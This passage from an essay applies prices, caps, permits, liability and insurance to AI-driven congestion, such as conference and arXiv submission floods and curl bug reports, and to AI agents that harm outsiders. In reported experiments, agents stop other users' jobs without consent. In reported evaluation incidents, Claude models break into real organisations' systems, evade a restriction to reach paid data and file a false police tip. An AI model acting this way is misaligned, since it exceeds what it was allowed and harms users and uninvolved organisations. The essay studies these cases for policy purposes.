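| arXiv | 2 a month per submitter | 40,363 (September 2026) | 42,152 (October 2026) |

None of these limits reduced total submissions, though the total might have grown more without them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC then listed 1,665. Submissions grew by 108% at STOC, compared with 50% and 66% at two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, which doesn't suggest that STOC's limit prevented many submissions.

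The main weakness of these limits is that they cap the number of papers per person but not the number of people who submit. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, so its general limit affects almost nobody directly. The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer is better targeted, because these made up about 20% of submissions and added reviewing work without adding anyone to do it. But it also gives newcomers a reason to list a qualified reviewer as an author of a paper the reviewer did not help write, and ICLR is watching for such "gift authorships".

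arXiv's limit has a similar loophole. It binds the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports the October record. October is a day longer than September, however, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Part of that rise may even be due to STOC. Under its new rules, STOC required authors to post every submission on arXiv by 2 November, so one venue's attempt to control a flood sent more papers to another.

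Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on volunteer moderators' time, but that time is the scarce resource. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Avasthi also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. Counting them seems right, since moderators have to deal with them too. The better objection is that the limit ignores quality, so it allows someone to post two useless papers in a month but makes someone with three excellent ones hold one back.

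STOC's video requirement deals with quality more directly. The *Author Video Instructions* require an author to spend 20 to 30 minutes explaining each paper on camera, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The requirement works like an access fee, except that authors spend time instead of money. An author who understands the proof can record the talk in an afternoon, but someone who only asked an AI for a proof may need weeks to learn it. STOC withdraws any paper without a video, so reviewers may have had to read fewer than the 1,665 papers counted before the video deadline.

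### Paying to report a bug

Volunteers who maintain free software have had the same trouble with AI-written reports of security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet, used to pay people who found real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that the share of reports that were genuine had fallen from more than 15% in the past to less than 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

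That removed one reason to send in guesses, but also a reward for careful work. It is hard to tell how well this worked, because AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws.

Stenberg had earlier considered a fee that the project would refund for a proper report, but thought it too hostile for an open project. Bornstein and Bedi describe the same arrangement for bottles in Michigan, where a deposit led people to return 95% of them after one year. With a $50 deposit, someone whose reports are genuine 5% of the time would lose an average of $47.50 per report, while an expert who is right 60% of the time would lose $20. If reading a false report takes $50 worth of the maintainers' time, this deposit is a correct Pigouvian tax on false reports. The maintainers would need to give forfeited deposits away, or they would profit from rejecting good reports.

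### When a cap does better than a price

The curl deposit puts a price on submitting, while STOC's limit caps the number of submissions. Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities helps organisers choose between the two when they can't predict how people will respond.

When officials misjudged the invented platform's profit, the tax did better than the cap if every unit of *w* did the same harm, but the cap did better if each extra unit did much more harm than the one before.

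Weitzman's general result depends on how quickly benefits and harms change. Let *c* be the rate at which the platform's profit from one more unit falls as *w* rises, and *d* the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises. Let *s*² be the variance of the officials' error about that profit. If *c* and *d* are constant, the tax beats the cap on average by

*s*²·(*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

For the invented platform, *c* is 1, and *s*² is 4 because the officials were equally likely to be wrong by 2 in either direction. The tax's advantage is therefore 2·(1 − *d*), so the cap is better when *d* is above 1.

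Congestion often has a threshold past which *d* is very large. Suppose a conference can review 1,200 papers properly, and each paper beyond that does $1,000 of harm by making reviewers rush. The organisers set a fee that they expect to bring in 1,200 papers, but 1,600 arrive. If the extra 400 are worth $300 each to their authors, those authors gain $120,000 and everyone else loses $400,000. A cap on the total would have prevented this. STOC received more papers than it forecast, even with its new rules, so a fee based on that forecast would probably have been too low.

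The bandwidth cost of an extra crawl stays roughly the same until the server nears capacity, which favours charging a price. Beyond that point, one more burst of requests can slow the site for everyone, so a limit is more suitable. A website can sensibly use both by charging for each page and refusing further requests when it is overloaded.

### Permits that people can trade

A cap on the total still leaves the question of who gets to use it. Tradable permits let the users settle this among themselves.

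Suppose two platforms each cause harm of 4*w*. One earns 12*w* − 0.5*w*² and the other 8*w* − 0.5*w*², but officials can't tell which is which. They require a permit for each unit of *w* and issue six to each platform. At *w* = 6, another unit is worth 6 to the first platform and 2 to the second, so both gain if the second sells a permit to the first at a price between those values. Trade stops when the first holds eight permits and the second four, because another unit is then worth 4 to each.

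| Rule | *w* at the two platforms | Society's total net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 each | 6 and 6 | 36 |
| 12 tradable permits | 8 and 4 | 40 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | 8 and 4 | 40 |

The permits sell for 4, the same as the correct tax. If both platforms turned out to be the more profitable kind, the total would stay at 12 and the permit price would rise to 6. Under the tax, *w* would instead rise to 8 at both platforms.

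Gift authorships at ICLR resemble an illegal trade in permits, because qualified reviewers have more submission slots than they need and newcomers have too few. If ICLR allowed the trade, it could limit the total number of slots and let the authors who value them most buy them. But rich laboratories would buy most of the slots, and their willingness to pay is a poor guide to a paper's quality.

In the model behind Bornstein and Bedi's permits for AI computing, *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the price of a permit, and a larger *k* means that the benefits of extra computing run out sooner. A company without the scheme uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units. With permits it uses

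(*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *k* and *a* are 1 and *b* is 3, use falls from 1 to 0.5. The permit price has the same effect as a tax of *b*. Even a company with plenty of permits cuts back, because it could sell any permits it doesn't use.

The proof assumes that each company's allowance of permits is fixed. But under the proposed formula, officials would set the allowance by multiplying the amount of computing a company does by a benchmark for energy efficiency. A company that did more computing would receive more permits, which weakens its reason to cut back. The scheme would reward efficiency, its main aim, without firmly limiting the total. It would also do little for an overloaded website, since a more efficient crawler can send even more requests.

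### Agents that get in one another's way

Agents also crowd one another. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one AI agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings with up to five models. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens but shared a budget of 100 million.

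The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The agents in the teams could send one another messages.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
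| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings. A single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. Teams that shared the computing budget without exchanging messages reached only 7% of the best possible value.

None of these experiments charged the agents, but a price might help in the merge queue, where teams rarely put the most valuable fixes first. If each agent had to bid for its place with its user's money, agents with unimportant fixes would bid less. But telling the agents the release manager's priorities, and having a team leader drop the last fix, raised the result to 97% without a charge.

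Charging agents to act would probably worsen another problem: many agents in larger teams never act. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

GPT and Qwen models took capacity from other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than similar runs without it, so the group often gained while the owner of the stopped job received nothing. A market would have made the agent buy that capacity from the job's owner.

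Prices may also work less smoothly on agents that make similar decisions. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same traffic warning tended to avoid the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but no agent did. A higher toll on one road could likewise send every copy of a model to the other.

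*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests the simple remedy of giving each agent a different arbitrary number. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups made up of one model completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6.00 without numbers, and 5.12 when all nine agents got the same number. Total requests for the main resource were almost the same whether the agents' numbers were different or identical, so the different numbers helped by spreading requests more evenly between groups. They did not help every model, since one chose the same resource whatever it was told. A lottery for places may therefore work better than a price when agents are identical, although their users' different budgets would make the agents less alike.

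### Taxes among artificial agents

In 2023 Yun Hua and colleagues tested taxes and subsidies on artificial agents in simple simulated worlds. A program learned how much to tax or subsidise each agent. In one world, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but agents earn their reward by picking apples. An agent that cleans therefore benefits the others without being rewarded, and a subsidy can correct this. The agents earned a higher total reward under the learned taxes and subsidies than under the other methods the researchers tested.

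Unlike a tax office, the program could observe the whole economy it was taxing and test different rates repeatedly without harming anyone. The agents also couldn't create new accounts. Even so, artificial agents can learn to avoid taxes. In the AI Economist, an earlier income tax simulation by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce what they owed.

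*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers markets in which AI agents trade with one another, partly sealed off from the human economy. It recommends putting safeguards in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise. A congestion charge would have to be automatic for the same reason. The paper also discusses auctions in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget, so that richer users can't outbid the rest. But if every new agent gets 100 credits, a user could get around this by registering ten agents and collecting 1,000.

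A fixed price per request avoids this problem. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 requests cost $100 whether they come from one account or a hundred. The seller doesn't need to know who is buying if the agent pays in advance. Cloudflare describes a payment system called x402 that lets agents pay this way without opening an account.

Free allowances bring the problem back. If the first 1,000 requests a day are free, the same agent can split its work between 100 accounts and pay nothing. Each allowance is worth $1 a day, so splitting stops being profitable if an account costs more than $30 to open and lasts only a month. That cost would also deter the ordinary readers whom the allowance is meant to protect.

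The alternative is to tie every agent to a verified person or company and set one allowance per person or company. STOC does something similar by requiring all authors to be human, so nobody can list an AI system as an extra author with five submissions of its own. On the web, people would have to prove who they were before their agents could read a page, and some would buy or borrow other people's identities to get more allowances.

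## AI agents that injure outsiders: liability, insurance and testing

Crowding harms many outsiders slightly, but an agent can also injure one outsider badly, for example by breaking into a company's computers. The usual remedy is a lawsuit, which works only if the victim notices the injury and can prove what it cost.

### What Anthropic's models did under test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into the systems of fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment had left the models connected, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

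Anthropic found these incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as a model getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. On 18 July another model, told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

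The organisations had to work out what the models had touched and secure their systems, and the police had to search their records. Anthropic paid for its own searches and offered the organisations help with repairs.

The organisations could sue Anthropic for negligence. Anthropic helped their case by writing in its own report that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents. A court could measure the hours spent on repairs, but American negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses. The federal computer-crime statute allows private suits only over intentional access, and usually only for losses of at least $5,000. It is unclear whose intention counts when a model breaks in by itself. The police would have almost no loss to claim, because nobody read the message.

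*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes two changes that would help such victims. Courts would extend negligence to cover financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. They would also let a victim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something close to a crime. Even with both changes, damages would cover the victim's repairs but not the risk that the next break-in hits a hospital.

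### Testing, approval and liability in one model

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) asks which rules would make a developer take that kind of risk into account. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effect on outsiders is harder to predict. The developer then either tests the algorithm on a small group or releases it to everyone, and either way learns how much harm it does. In a second period, the developer sells it to everyone or withdraws it.

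Let *u* be the algorithm's usefulness and *h* the harm, in the same units, that it does to the developer and to each of the *N* people in a country. Society should allow the release only if *u* is at least (*N* + 1)·*h*, but an unregulated developer releases it whenever *u* is at least *h*.

In an invented example, an agent brings in $10 million a month and is worth the same amount to its users. Each month of full use does either $2 million or $60 million of harm to outsiders, with a one-in-five chance that the higher figure is right, so the expected harm is $13.6 million a month. One month of testing or selling is enough to learn which figure is right, and testing does negligible harm.

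| Rule | What the developer does | Society's average net gain over a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Sells all year, whatever the harm | −$43.2 million |
| Compulsory test only | Tests for a month, then sells whatever the result | −$39.6 million |
| Liability up to the month's revenue | Sells at once, stops after a month if the harm is high | $66.8 million |
| The same liability and a compulsory test | Tests for a month, then sells only if the harm is low | $70.4 million |
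| Full liability | Tests for a month, then sells only if the harm is low | $70.4 million |

Testing alone achieves little because the developer has no reason to act on a bad result. Under full liability, a developer that sold an untested agent would pay an average of $13.6 million in damages in the first month, against revenue of $10 million, so it tests first.

Limited liability weakens this incentive. If the developer never pays more than the month's revenue, its average damages for the first month fall to $3.6 million and skipping the test becomes profitable. But once it knows that the harm is high, it stops selling, because damages take all the revenue and it also suffers a little of the harm itself. In this example, limited liability therefore distorts only the decision whether to test, and a compulsory test corrects that. The developer loses a month of sales during the test, which is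 a waste if the agent was clearly safe, but a small one if the agent then sells for years.

A regulator that required the test and then approved or refused the agent would also reach $70.4 million. But approval can still lead the developer to choose a worse design. Suppose a bold design earns $10 million a month and does $6 million of harm, while a cautious one earns $8 million and does $1 million of harm. The regulator would approve either, because each does more good than harm. The developer would pick the bold design because it earns more, although the cautious one is better for society by $3 million a month. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would pick the cautious design.

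The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reaches a different conclusion because it assumes developers are more optimistic than regulators. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of high harm is one in 50, it expects to pay only about $3.2 million for the first month even under full liability, so it skips the test. A tax on expected harm would have to correct for the developer's beliefs, and developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less. The paper now recommends that the regulator choose between full release and a limited test, then use the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal.

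That recommendation depends on two choices in the new model. Outcomes are evaluated using the regulator's beliefs, so the model never counts a regulator's excessive fear as a mistake. The model also starts with an existing algorithm, so it leaves out the design decision that made approval insufficient in 2023. Liability still seems useful for influencing that decision, even if developers underestimate what they will have to pay.

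Both versions also assume that a small test does little harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a few hundred users, but Claude models broke into three organisations in just six test runs. The 2023 combination makes the developer liable only for harm after the test. If an agent can reach the internet, its developer should also be liable for harm during the test.

Small tests can also miss harm. In the 2026 version, the chance of learning anything from *m* users is (*m*/*k*)^α, where *k* is the number needed for certainty and α is below 1. If *k* is a million and α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has only a 10% chance of revealing anything. The economists list polarisation as one of the harms, but a small test, like the feed experiments, would miss effects that appear only when everyone uses a product.

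### Punitive damages for near misses

Limited liability weakens the incentive to prevent harm most for the worst outcomes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in the magazine Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers in advance for disasters too large for them to pay for, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that they can afford. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The remaining $900 billion has an expected cost of $90 million a year. If the same weakness causes a minor injury every two years on average, adding $180 million to each award makes the developer pay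 that expected cost. This addition accounts for victims whom nobody could compensate, unlike the damage multiplier for social media, which accounted for victims who never sue.

American courts could not easily do this now. Victims must prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages, according to Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, the rule for people who keep wild animals or use dynamite.

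A company could, however, prevent the minor injuries without making a disaster less likely. A filter that blocked messages to police websites would stop false tips and do nothing else. In a reply to a comment on his summary, Weil accepts this and says the formula should depend heavily on elasticity, which is how much the risk of disaster falls when a company reduces the minor injury. The addition might then be close to zero for a false tip, but large for a break-in that continued after the model had identified the system as real, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents. Nobody has measured these elasticities, so a court would have to rely on experts who disagreed.

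Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. If the minor injury happened only once in 2,000 years on average, the addition would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer in the example could pay.

Ramakrishnan's objection that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks seems the most serious. Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them, and at least two of the organisations would probably never have known otherwise. A company facing $180 million for each discovery would have reason not to look. If outsiders uncovered one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make disclosure cheaper. A company that never searched could not be penalised for hiding what it found, so the law would also have to require searches. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government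 bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly.

Ramakrishnan also defends negligence because it lets a court consider benefits to outsiders. A model that finds security flaws may help defenders more than it helps attackers, but a developer that is strictly liable for every attack still has reason to withhold it. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still gain by blocking the requests that might lead to a lawsuit.

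Ramakrishnan and two co-authors earlier called tort law a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the central policy problem. This argument is good for injuries that somebody will report, but much weaker for those that only the developer can find.

### Developer, deployer or user

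In the case of the false tip, Anthropic built the model, deployed it and chose the task, so nobody else was to blame. Usually these roles are split between a developer who trains the model, a deployer who builds it into a service, and a user who tells it what to do. Even in the break-ins, another firm ran the environment in which the tests went wrong.

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) propose dividing liability between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. This is sensible because a shop that uses an agent cannot retrain the model, and the developer has no way to know which of the shop's messages need checking.

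A fixed split of damages can weaken everyone's incentives to take precautions. Suppose the shop could prevent $30,000 of expected harm by spending $20,000 on having a person approve certain messages. If courts divide every award equally, the shop saves only $15,000, so it doesn't take the precaution. Courts can solve this by making whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution pay the whole award, but they have to know which precautions were worthwhile.

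Developers and deployers can also reassign the cost by contract. They already deal with each other, so the bargaining Coase described is far more realistic here than among millions of voters. A large developer could, however, push the liability onto a small deployer that cannot pay. Letting the injured person collect from either one would protect them against this.

### What the law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. Only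 individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an agent had broken into could not use it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims bring claims based on fault. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), which uses the directive as a case study, notes that victims can find it harder to get redress for harm from algorithms than from ordinary products. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

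In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to disclose how they guard against severe misuse, but they don't give injured people a right to sue. Another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, which resembled Weil's approach, would have made developers strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be wrongful if a human did it.

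One bill introduced in Congress that year, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Another, the RISE Act, would shield developers who publish enough about their systems from some suits over professionals' use of AI. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a supporter had said would avoid liability rules that differed from state to state. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July.

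### An insurance premium as a price on risk

Insurance can turn uncertain future damages into a yearly premium. Suppose a company's agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $50 million of harm. The expected cost is $50,000, so an insurer would charge that plus its expenses. If human approval of risky actions halves the chance, and the insurer can verify that the company uses it, the premium falls by at least $25,000. The company then has a reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than it saves in premiums, much as it would under a Pigouvian tax. If the premium doesn't depend on safeguards, the company has less reason to be careful than it would have without insurance.

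To set such a premium, an insurer needs to know how many tasks agents carry out, how often they injure someone, how much each injury costs and which safeguards were in place. Anthropic's July figures provide little of this, even though they come from a large search. It found only three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, so the true rate could easily be a fifth of the observed one or three times as high. The models were also trying to break into computers without the usual safeguards, so their rate is a poor guide to how often an agent that books travel would injure someone. Each incident involved a different model, and developers replace models before insurers can collect years of claims.

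Injuries are also harder to insure when they happen together. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays roughly $100 million every year. If all the shops use the same model and a faulty update causes all the claims at once, the insurer pays, on average, nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from policies sold to companies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialists do sell cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did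 at the start. Such a policy might not pay for harm caused by an agent that was equally dangerous at the start.

Weil's plan would make insurance compulsory, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). Insurance would help pay victims when a bankrupt developer could not, up to the policy's limit, and would give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safeguards. But if no insurer were willing to cover a model, the requirement would effectively ban it, and insurers may refuse either because the model is dangerous or because they lack data.
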